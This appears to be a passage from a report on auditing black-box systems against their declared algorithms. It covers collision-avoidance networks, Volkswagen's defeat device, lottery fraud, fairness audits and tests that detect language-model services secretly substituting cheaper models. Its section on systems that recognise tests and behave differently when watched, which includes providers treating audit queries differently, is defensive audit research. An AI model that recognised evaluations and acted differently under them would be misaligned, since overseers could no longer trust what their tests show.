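*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the small networks with lookup tables, entry by entry. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the table entries for "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the entries for a turn.

The overall agreement rate therefore depends heavily on which encounters the investigator samples. One network matched 97.76% of the "clear of conflict" entries and 57.44% of the others. It would match 97.4% of a sample in which one encounter in 100 needs a turn, and 77.6% of a sample in which half do. Everyday flight is probably closer to the first sample.

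These figures are much lower than the 90% to 94% that Julian and colleagues reported for their large network, but the networks may not be the only reason. Boniol and colleagues used five tables of about 90 million entries each, so their tables were probably a different version from the one the networks were based on, which had 120 million entries in all. Each small network also covers only one range of times until the two aircraft reach the same height, and the paper is unclear about whether the comparison stayed within that range. An auditor would have to settle both points before treating the mismatches as departures from a declared algorithm.

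### Bak and Tran's search for collisions

For years, many researchers studying the networks had no table to compare them with. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the training data as unavailable and evaluates repaired networks by how closely they match the originals.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) looked for near collisions instead of mismatches. They counted a near collision when the two aircraft were at the same height and within 500 feet of each other horizontally. They assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once and an intruder that flew straight.

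They worked backwards from the near collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible piece of advice. They then ran the networks on rounded versions of those positions and kept the ones where the networks gave that advice. They repeated this step until they reached a starting point beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. Finally, they replayed the whole encounter without rounding to check that the near collision still happened.

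The first search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. They describe four cases in detail.

| What happened | Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but too late | 140 | 1,113 |
| The aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path, and the system turned it back | 114 | 1,100 |
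| The system kept ordering a right turn in the last few seconds | 964 | 1,198 |
| The system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near collision | 111 | 390 |

Random simulation was much less effective. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same height, and found an average of 17 near collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so more than nine batches in ten would find none. A tester with one of those empty batches could correctly report an upper limit of one failure in 500,000 random encounters, but would have missed the third case in the table. Its own speed is nearly three times higher than in any failure that random simulation found with different starting heights.

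Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, show how much such rates depend on the sampling. When they varied only the two speeds and fixed the other starting conditions, near collisions were several hundred times as common as when they varied all of them.

Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, no near collision can occur if the system rounds its inputs before running the networks and its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It required only running the networks, so an outsider with enough queries could do the same. But rounding also makes a network behave like a large lookup table, as they point out, so the test with two nearby encounters would no longer work.

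### Did the original table fail too?

Bak and Tran don't report replaying their four cases on the original table, so the cases show that the networks can be unsafe but not that they differ from the table.

The table might well have failed in the first case too, because the networks presumably inherited their limited range from it. The fourth case looks more like a fault in the network. The advice changed just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near collision. Settling either case would require replaying it on the table.

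The table isn't a perfect standard of safety either. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proposed ten properties that the networks should have and checked them on some of the networks. Boniol and colleagues later checked the properties on the tables. Four failed on at least one table, including some that had held on the networks tested earlier. A network can therefore give an unsafe answer because it correctly reproduces an unsafe table entry.

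One of the ten properties, which applies only when the previous advice was a weak left turn, gives better evidence of a real departure. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that an original network violated this property on an input where the network and the table disagreed. Boniol and colleagues found that their table for weak left turns satisfies the property. Unless the difference comes from the version of the table, the network's mistake did not come from the table.

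### Trying every input

An investigator who can try every input doesn't need a statistical limit. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million queries per second would take 72 minutes. Testing a function of two such numbers at the same rate would take about 585,000 years.

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, say that neural networks like those for ACAS Xu can't be certified for use on aircraft unless someone exhaustively verifies that they are safe. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, exhaustively checked two simplified open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. They compared a network with the original table at every entry and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. The finished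 system looks for a stored correction first and runs the network only if it finds none.

In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97% of entries, and the corrections made the combined system right on all of them. The combined system took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal turns, and more than ten times less for climbs and descents. The full tables can be up to 10,000 times larger than these, so checking every entry would take correspondingly longer.

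The check covers the table's entries but not the values between them. If the deployed system rounds its measurements to the nearest entry before looking for a correction, the result holds in flight too. Otherwise the network could give wrong advice between two entries where it is right. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design that covered these gaps by proving agreement over whole regions, but those proofs required access to the network's weights.

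Even a complete match doesn't identify the algorithm, as with mergesort and quicksort. The combined system gives the same advice as the table at every entry, although a neural network produces most of it. Boniol and colleagues built another exact replacement, a binary decision diagram, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the digits of the input and shares branches wherever the remaining tests are the same. They replaced tables of 944 megabytes with diagrams of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and checked the resulting code against every entry.

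An exhaustive test also depends on what the investigator counts as an input. The decision diagrams match the tables for every encounter with one intruder. They can't directly replace the tables when there is more than one, because ACAS Xu then combines the scores for each intruder, and the diagrams store only the final advice.

### Functions with a structure to check

An investigator can test some functions without a reference implementation because of their mathematical structure. In the early 1990s, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published such a test for linear functions. A function is linear in their sense if applying it to the sum of any two inputs gives the same result as applying it to each input and adding the answers.

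Suppose an operator declares a function that takes four binary digits and returns 1 if an odd number of the first, third and fourth digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Simple error-checking codes use functions like this. Each round of the test adds two inputs by adding the digits in each position separately and treating 1 + 1 as 0.

1. The investigator picks two inputs at random, say 1010 and 0110.
2. Adding them gives 1100.
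3. The investigator sends all three inputs to the system. The declared function returns 0 for 1010, 1 for 0110 and 1 for 1100.
4. The first two answers add up to 0 + 1 = 1, which matches the third, so the system passes this round.

A linear function passes every round, so a single failure shows that the system isn't computing one. If the system differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, each round fails with probability at least δ. By the same calculation as before, about 3/δ rounds without a failure give 95% confidence that the system differs from some linear function on less than a fraction δ of inputs. For δ = 1%, this takes 300 rounds, or 900 queries.

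The test doesn't identify which linear function the system is close to. But any two different linear functions of this kind disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random inputs with known answers would almost certainly reveal if it was the wrong one. An investigator who already has a reference implementation could get the same 1% limit from 300 direct comparisons, so the test wouldn't save them any queries.

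The structure also lets users correct a system that is occasionally wrong. To find the answer for an input x, they pick a random input r, ask for the answers to r and to x + r, and add the two. The r cancels out and leaves the answer for x. Each query, taken separately, is equally likely to be any input, so if the system is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. With five different values of r, the majority answer is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. This holds for every x, including those on which the system always gives the wrong answer.

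Most deployed systems have much less structure than this. If the lender's rule approves two applicants, it must also approve someone with their combined income and combined debt, but if it refuses two, it may approve or refuse the combined applicant. An investigator could test the relation for approvals without knowing the thresholds. But the learned substitute would also pass if it applied limits of 29,400 and 40.4% to everyone, because the relation holds for any pair of thresholds.

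## What if a system behaves differently when it is tested?

The limits in the previous section assume that the deployed system treats test queries like any others. If it can recognise a test, the answers an investigator collects are no longer a sample of the answers users get. The lender, for example, could apply its declared rule to applications it recognises as tests and its learned substitute to the rest. After 3,000 matches, the investigator could still say with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 test applications gets a wrong answer, but this limit wouldn't apply to real applications.

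If the system recognises only some tests, the limit is weaker but still exists. Suppose the system recognises a share r of the test queries, whatever their content, and answers those as declared. If it departs from the declared algorithm for a share d of users, the investigator sees departures on only (1 − r) × d of the queries. A run of n matches therefore limits d to about 3/(n × (1 − r)). With 3,000 matches, the limit is one in 1,000 if the system recognises no tests and one in 100 if it recognises 90% of them, and there is no limit if it recognises them all.

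A mismatch keeps its full value, because a system that breaks its declared rule during a test has still broken it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable exhaust-measuring equipment and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the work. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases. The award for the project was only about $69,000, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre.

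*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) labels the cars A, B and C. A and B had the same 2-litre engine, but A stored NOx in a trap, while B broke it down by injecting urea into the exhaust. C had a 3-litre engine and also used urea. The researchers rented A and C from hire companies and got B from a private owner, so no manufacturer had a chance to prepare the cars.

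They chose five routes: a motorway, the centres of three cities, and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. They also had A and B tested in the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Test | A (g/km) | B (g/km) | C (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory cycle | 0.02 | 0.02 | not tested |
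| Motorway, Los Angeles area | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Central Los Angeles | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mountain road | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Central San Diego | 1.48 | 0.68 | not tested |
| Central San Francisco | not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

Depending on the route, A emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and B roughly 5 to 20 times. C stayed close to the limit except on the mountain road, so urea systems could work well in ordinary driving.

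The most telling comparison is between the laboratory and central Los Angeles, because regulators originally developed the laboratory cycle from a route through that city, and the researchers drove almost the same route. A still emitted about 45 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory, and B about 50 times as much.

Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent causes. The cars reported no faults, and their emission controls worked in the laboratory. Each road test began with a warm engine, which should have made emissions lower than in the laboratory, where the cycle includes a cold start. On some trips car A cleaned its soot filter, which raises NOx, but its emissions on those trips were at most about double those on the same route without cleaning.

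The measurements didn't show why the cars polluted more on the road. On a trip of about 4,000 km between California and Washington State, B averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. The researchers didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be using less urea so that drivers had to refill it less often.

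They also left the manufacturers' names out of the report. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified A and B as Volkswagens, and Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) named them as a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the university's results led CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to investigate. In September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, which makes emission controls less effective in normal driving.

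### The cause in the engine software

In an official laboratory test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed, published series of speeds. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues found the code, labelled "acoustic condition", that Volkswagen's engine software used to detect these tests. It compared the distance the car had covered with the time taken, and kept the car in its cleaner mode while the two matched an official test. Once the car had deviated from every stored test profile, the software could switch to other settings, such as feeding less exhaust gas back into the engine. Feeding exhaust back reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter.

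The researchers worked partly from technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared online. They couldn't be sure the documents were genuine, so they checked that the key parts matched the code. One of them, Felix Domke, had earlier found the same function in his own Volkswagen's software. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he describes driving the car through the test cycle and recording data to confirm that the function worked as he had inferred from the code.

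Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for the function in other versions of the software. It looked for code that uses the same time value to look up two curves and then checks whether the distance driven lies between the results. The program compared those curves with known test cycles. It examined 926 versions and flagged 406 as containing a potential defeat device. In 247 of these, the researchers confirmed that recognising a test changed the settings for recirculating exhaust.

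The road tests had shown the discrepancy in two cars, and the code showed the mechanism, including in many versions that nobody had tested on the road. Code analysis can also miss defeat devices. The search program looked only for comparisons with test profiles, so it would not have found the device that the researchers identified in the Fiat 500X by reading its documents and software. That device used a timer to make the car clean its NOx trap less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of an official test.

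A test can also become less useful once a manufacturer knows about it. In December 2014, while CARB was investigating, Volkswagen released for some cars software that checked for an additional sign of a laboratory test.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felony counts in 2017, including obstruction of justice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion over about 590,000 diesel vehicles sold in the United States. The plea established intent, which exhaust measurements alone couldn't have done.

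### A lottery with predictable dates

A system can also pass tests without recognising them, if it misbehaves so rarely that a tester is unlikely to observe it.

On 29 December 2010, a ticket bought in Des Moines, Iowa, won a $16.5 million jackpot in the American lottery game Hot Lotto. Nobody claimed the prize for nearly a year. A lawyer then tried to claim it for a trust in Belize, but withdrew the claim when Iowa's lottery insisted on knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014, investigators released security-camera footage of the buyer, and people recognised Eddie Tipton, who was in charge of information security at the association that ran the game. He had also written software for its random-number generators. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2015, before anyone knew how he had predicted the numbers.

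Investigators later linked his brother and friends to jackpots won in Colorado in 2005, Wisconsin in 2007 and Oklahoma in 2011, all on 23 November or 29 December. Wisconsin still had the computer from its draw. Forensic examiners found code on it that made the results predictable on those two dates and on 27 May, if the draw was on a Wednesday or Saturday evening. When they recreated the draw of 29 December 2007, the program produced the same winning numbers. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

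An independent laboratory had certified the generator. Laboratories check random-number generators partly by testing whether a long series of results is evenly spread and free of patterns. But 10 million draws made with the computer's clock set to a day in April would not show how the generator behaves in December. Each of the three dates falls on a Wednesday or Saturday in about two years out of seven, so a game with draws on those two days would have a predictable draw less than once a year on average. A single draw on one of those dates would also look as random as any other.

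A tester who suspects that the date matters can look for repeated results. Suppose that only 200 combinations are possible on a predictable date. Forty trial draws with the clock set to that date would then have about a 98% chance of including a repeat. In a fair game that draws six numbers from 49, there are about 14 million combinations, so the chance would be about one in 18,000. Running 40 trials for every draw scheduled over ten years would take about 42,000 trials, which is easy for a computer. The test would still miss a condition unrelated to date or time, because the tester has to choose which conditions to vary.

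### A definition of clean behaviour

*Software Doping* (Biewer, 2023) calls software doped if the manufacturer has deliberately given it a hidden function that isn't in the interest of the user or society. A system's outputs don't show anyone's intentions or interests, so the earlier *Is Your Software on Dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) proposed several definitions of clean software that refer only to inputs and outputs.

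One of these definitions, robust cleanness, starts from a set of standard inputs, such as the official test cycle. The investigator chooses one distance measure for inputs and another for outputs, then sets a limit for each. The system is robustly clean if every input within the input limit of a standard input produces an output within the output limit of the standard input's output. In symbols, if i is a standard input and d(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then their outputs o and o′ must satisfy d(o, o′) ≤ κₒ.

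Biewer describes a car that emits 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the official European cycle but 240 milligrams when someone drives the same cycle 5 km/h slower. He would count this as a violation. A related definition allows a larger change in output for a larger change in input, so an investigator could accept an extra 40 milligrams for a change of 5 km/h and an extra 80 for a change of 10 km/h.

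For a system with random outputs, the definition compares the sets of outputs the system could produce for the two inputs. The Hot Lotto generator would fail if the date counted as part of the input, because changing the date from 28 to 29 December changed the set of possible draws when it should not have.

To test a car, an investigator first measures its emissions on the official cycle. The recorded results and the two limits define the range of emissions a clean car could produce on similar drives. The investigator then drives a slightly different series of speeds and checks whether the emissions stay within that range. A single result outside it is a violation. Biewer's method also uses the results so far to choose new drives that seem likely to come close to the limit.

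The researchers tried this on a diesel Nissan in a laboratory. When they added regular waves to the speeds of the official cycle, NOx emissions rose by more than the limit they had set, so the car failed. Biewer also describes LolaDrives, a phone app that tells drivers whether a trip meets the official conditions for a road emissions test.

A failure doesn't prove deliberate cheating. A poorly designed engine can also respond badly to unusual driving, and the verdict can change with how strict the chosen limits are. The definition also barely constrains behaviour on inputs far from the standard ones, so a car could pass and still pollute heavily on a mountain road.

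Some legitimate algorithms also fail the test for cleanness. The lender's declared rule refuses an applicant earning 29,999 and approves one earning 30,000, a large change in output for a tiny change in input. Cleanness is therefore better suited to physical measurements than to rules with thresholds. Its advantage is that it requires no declared algorithm or reference implementation, only agreement on how much the outputs may change.

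### Guarantees when the operator can change its answers

In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang considered an auditor who wants to estimate the difference between two groups' approval rates. The operator may replace its model after the audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it is within a chosen margin of the true difference for every model in the hypothesis class that fits those answers.

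How much the auditor can guarantee depends on that class. If the lender can use only rules with a single income threshold, the earlier halving search finds the threshold in seven queries, and the threshold determines every group's approval rate. The lender can't then switch to a different rule without contradicting an earlier answer.

Now suppose the lender can use any rule at all. It has 10,000 possible applicants, half of them in each group, and the auditor submits 500 from each. Even if the lender approves the same number of submitted applicants from each group, it could still approve all of the other 4,500 in one group and none in the other, so the true difference in approval rates could be as large as 90 percentage points.

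In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues proved more generally that if the operator's models can fit any data, no way of choosing queries does better than random sampling. Their experiments also showed that the flexible models companies commonly use are particularly hard to audit in this way.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Bourrée and colleagues studied an operator that changes its answers to the auditor but not to its users. Their auditor already knows the correct answers to some queries. For example, the auditor might have private records of 1,000 past borrowers, 500 in each group, that show who repaid. Suppose the lender's model is correct for 90% of these borrowers and would approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other. To make the approval rates look equal, the lender has to change at least 100 answers. If it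 changes them without knowing who repaid, about 90 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong ones become right, so its accuracy falls to about 82%.

An auditor who knows what accuracy to expect may notice that it has fallen. Bourrée and colleagues used experiments on two standard data sets to measure how much unfairness an operator could hide before the auditor detected it. They also showed that the auditor can't rely on a public data set to detect hidden unfairness, because the operator can see the data too.

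These methods don't help much against the lender at the start of this section. It gives auditors exactly the answers the declared rule requires, so those answers are consistent and correct. To catch it, an investigator needs some of the answers it gives to users.

### Ordinary use and users' records

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. The West Virginia researchers drove hired and privately owned cars on public roads, and the Instacart investigators asked real customers to fill their own baskets. By the earlier formula, reducing the share of tests that the system recognises from 90% to zero makes the same number of matches ten times as informative. But that share is hard to estimate, because a tester can't easily tell whether a system has recognised a query. The same problem arises when a language model's provider treats audit queries differently from other queries.

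Varying a test also helps if the system recognises a fixed set of conditions. According to Green Living Guy's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015), a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to carmakers that it was adding tests designed to find defeat devices. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* presents a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in a car's settings by testing the vehicle, without access to its code.

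Records from real users also help because the system produced the answers in them before the audit, so the operator can no longer change what it told people. If the records include every input that the declared algorithm needs, the investigator can run those inputs through a reference implementation and look for mismatches. But records often lack some of the inputs. For example, a refused applicant may keep the lender's letter but not know what income the lender had on file. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so a limit calculated from their records may not apply to everyone.

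An investigator without a reference implementation can compare the answers a system gives through two different channels. *On the Relevance of APIs Facing Fairwashed Audits* (Bourrée et al., 2023) considers a regulator that can query a platform through an official channel and also collect what the platform shows on its public pages. If the operator changes only the answers in the official channel, the two sources will differ. If they differ on 5% of queries, comparing both sources on 59 randomly chosen queries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one difference.

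The two channels can give different answers for innocent reasons, such as an update between the queries or a difference in the user's location. Sending both queries at the same moment, as the Instacart volunteers did, rules out an update. If every pair of answers matches, the investigator has evidence that users get the same answers as the regulator, but still has to check whether those answers follow the declared algorithm.

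## Can users tell which language model a service is running?

A company that sells access to a language model usually declares its algorithm by naming the model. Customers send text to an endpoint, an internet address where the service offers that model, and get text back. Large models are expensive to run, so the company could save money by quietly sending some or all requests to a smaller model, a compressed copy or an older release. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $5.00 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Resellers, who take payment for well-known models and pass the requests on, can save money the same way, and their customers can't see where the requests go.

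### Why a single answer isn't enough

Language models usually choose tokens at random, so the same model can answer one question in several ways, and two different models can give the same answer.

Suppose the declared model gives 7 in 60% of its answers to "pick a number from 1 to 10", and a cheaper model gives 7 in 40%. A single 7 favours the declared model by only 1.5 to 1. If 60 out of 100 answers are 7, the evidence favours it by about 3,300 to 1. The investigator has to compare distributions of answers, which takes many queries.

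Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most likely token every time, but some services ignore the setting, and small numerical differences between computers can still change the text. Asking the model for its name doesn't help either, because the operator can add a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's text) that tells a substitute model to claim any name.

### Open weights and closed models

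Some makers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. An auditor can use this copy as a reference implementation that doesn't depend on the service or the maker. The auditor can choose its settings, collect as many answers as needed, and calculate how likely the model is to produce any given text, including text from the service.

The makers of closed models keep the weights secret, so an auditor can compare a reseller only with the maker's own endpoint, which is another black box. If the two match, the reseller is probably passing requests to the maker, but the match doesn't show that the maker is running the model it has announced.

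The maker's endpoint can also change. In March 2026, Fang and colleagues recorded the answers that Z.AI's endpoint gave for its GLM-5 model. In a repeat test soon afterwards, the answers to 4.2% of the questions differed, and by September 16.5% did. An auditor still using the March answers could have blamed an honest reseller for the difference.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could come from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and the reference, several times each, and measures how similar the texts are within each set and between the two sets. If texts from the same source are more alike than texts from different sources, the distributions probably differ. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles all the texts into two new sets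 and recalculates this difference in similarity to see how large it could be by chance.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for a colour. The reference answers "red" three times and "blue" once, and the service answers "blue" three times and "red" once. Half of the pairs of answers within each set match, compared with 6 of the 16 pairs between the sets. But 49% of all possible shuffles of the answers between the two sets would give a gap at least as large, so these eight answers are almost no evidence of a difference. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would give a gap as large as the one observed.

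Gao and colleagues' test measures the similarity of texts by comparing them position by position. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against a range of alterations to a model. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and eleven gave a distribution of text that differed from that of Meta's published weights. Compression or extra training could have caused this, so the result doesn't show that eleven services had swapped the model for another.

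A service might notice an auditor who keeps sending the same prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one answer per prompt, so the auditor can use ordinary prompts from real conversations. The test requires a local copy of the model the service claims to run.

1. The auditor gets one answer from the service and many answers, say 100, from the local copy.
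2. The auditor scores all of them with the local copy. At each point in an answer, the copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer whose three tokens rank 1st, 1st and 4th scores 0.46.
3. The auditor finds where the service's score falls among the local scores. If it is higher than 73 of the 100, its position is 0.73.

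If the service runs the same model with the same settings, this position is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so over many prompts about a tenth of the positions should be below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A different model will often produce tokens that the local copy ranks low, so too many positions will be close to 1.

With the same number of calls to the service, this test had more power than the two-sample test in every situation Zhu and colleagues tried. In one, the service answered some requests with a compressed copy of the model Gemma-2-9b-it. But the test reduces each answer to a single score, so it would miss a substitute model that produced different text with the same distribution of scores.

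### Questions that separate models

An auditor can ask questions that different models tend to answer differently, instead of using ordinary prompts. LLMmap, an earlier method, sends eight fixed queries and finds which model in a library gives the most similar answers. A dishonest service could learn to recognise those eight queries and pass them to the model it claims to run.

Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, uses new questions for each declared model, asking for facts near the limit of what that model knows. Most models agree on common facts, and if a question is too obscure, a model may give a different answer each time. Some questions between these extremes get a consistent answer from one model and different answers from others.

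1. The auditor asks the maker's endpoint to suggest obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling points of rare chemicals.
2. The auditor asks the endpoint each question several times with different settings and keeps those that get a consistent answer. Usually the auditor also drops any question that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
3. The auditor asks the remaining questions again and counts how often the endpoint disagrees with its own recorded answers.
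4. The auditor sends the questions to the reseller and checks whether it disagrees with the recorded answers more often than the maker's endpoint could plausibly do.

GPT-5.4, for instance, gave 126°C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. A reseller's GPT-5.4 should give an answer within 3°C of that. The figure doesn't have to be correct, because a mistake that the model repeats is as useful for identifying it as a right answer.

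When Claude Opus 4.6 was compared with itself on 681 questions, its answers differed on 4.3% of them. Allowing for chance in that measurement, the true rate could be as high as about 6.4%. A reseller therefore fails the test only if its answers differ from the model's on roughly 8% or more of the questions.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 models against one another. They detected the substitution in all 155 cases where the substitute was cheaper or in the same price range, and raised no false alarms when they retested each model against itself. They detected only 72 of the 85 substitutions by a model from a higher price range, because a stronger model often gets the same facts right.

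*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a method in which the auditor asks for short random strings of digits or coin flips. Language models are poor at producing random sequences, and each has its own biases. The auditor collects strings from the reference model and likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to estimate which model wrote a string. The method works for closed models and uses the same requests for every model.

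IRIS also detects differences that aren't caused by substitution. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of providers offering the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in compression and in the low-level code that runs the models.

### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

An honest service can differ from the reference in several ways:

- **Numerical precision.** Many services store weights with fewer digits, which saves memory but slightly changes the probabilities.
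- **System prompts.** A service may add its own instructions, for example to make answers suit customer support.
- **Sampling defaults.** Services choose different temperatures, and some apply penalties that discourage the model from repeating words.
- **Updates.** The maker or the service may have moved to a new version since the auditor collected the reference answers.

Whether these count as departures from the declaration depends on how detailed it is, as with the two versions of Euclid's method. A service that runs a compressed copy has departed from its declaration if it promised full precision, but perhaps not if it gave only the model's name.

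Fang and colleagues tested several methods on five models, each under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. This gave 30 cases with the declared model and 60 with a substitute.

| Method | Honest cases flagged | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Two-sample test | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

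The comparison comes from KBF's developers, who had to adapt some of the other methods. It is also a little unfair to the two-sample test, which is meant to detect changes in the distribution of text, because a new system prompt does change that distribution. But an auditor who used the test to detect substitution would have wrongly accused almost all the honest resellers.

KBF is tolerant enough that it flagged none of nine endpoints running compressed versions of two models, so a customer who is paying for full precision needs a more sensitive test. It can also raise false alarms. One correctly declared model failed the test when a system prompt asked for approximate answers, because 20% of its answers differed from the recorded ones.

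For models with open weights, the auditor can run a local copy under many plausible settings and check whether any of them would explain the service's answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test that needs only the returned text. Changes in settings tend to make all of a service's answers slightly more or less probable under the local copy, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that are very improbable.

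If the local copy would have assigned probability p to a token, the token's surprise is −ln p. The auditor adds up the surprise of all the tokens in an answer and compares the total with what would be expected if the copy had written the answer. For example, if the total is 70, and totals for the copy's own answers would average 40 with a standard deviation of 8, the answer scores (70 − 40)/8 = 3.75.

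The auditor doesn't know the service's temperature, so they try values from 0.30 to 1.80 and pick the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects all the answers. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, the auditor repeats the procedure on the local copy's own answers under 16 to 19 different settings and uses the lowest limit that keeps false alarms below about 5% in all of them. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

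Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary endpoints that they had reason to think were honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When they left repetition penalties out of the range of settings, the test flagged the endpoint run by Qwen3.8-27B's own developer in 27% of audits with short answers. Another service disclosed that it added its own system prompt, and even with the full range of settings, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

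### When only some requests are diverted

A service could send most requests to the declared model and a few to a cheaper one. If it diverts 5% of requests at random, an auditor needs to send 59 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching the cheaper model at least once, by the same calculation as for rare mismatches.

The auditor also has to recognise the substitute's answers. If only one in five of them looks different from anything the declared model would write, 1% of all answers reveal the substitution, and the auditor needs 299 requests.

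IRIS sets a threshold so that only a small share of the reference model's own answers, often about 5%, count as unusual. If 65% of the substitute's answers count as unusual, diverting 5% of requests to the substitute raises the overall share from 5% to 8%. Detecting that increase 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes roughly 700 requests.

An auditor can use the same figures to estimate how much traffic the service is diverting. If f is the share of unusual answers from the service, a the share from the reference and q the share from the substitute, the estimated fraction diverted is (f − a)/(q − a). With a = 5%, q = 65% and f = 23%, this gives 18/60, or 30%. An auditor who doesn't know the substitute can set q to its maximum, 100%, which gives a minimum of 18/95, or about 19%, apart from sampling error.

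Before the auditor contacts the service, IRIS runs a small trial on known models to choose how many requests to send. In tests on commercial models with 30% of requests diverted to a substitute, it detected the diversion 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures leave out pairs of models that it couldn't distinguish well enough. For known substitutes, its estimate of the diverted share was within four percentage points of the truth.

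KBF is cheap partly because it puts up to ten questions in each request, but this makes it weaker against diversion. A set of 300 questions takes about 30 requests, and if the service diverts 5% of requests, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 reaches the substitute. Fang and colleagues ran simulations with recorded answers, sending every question twice. KBF detected diversion 95% of the time only when the service diverted at least 15% to 34% of requests to cheap models, or 22% to 55% to models of a similar class.

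API-TAIL can detect smaller shares of substituted answers if the models are different enough. Mei and colleagues mixed real answers from substitute models into the declared model's answers and audited 200 answers at a time. When 5% came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from another developer, the test detected the substitution in 56% to 96% of audits, depending on the declared model and the length of the answers. When 5% came from Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the declared model, the test usually detected it in less than 20% of audits.

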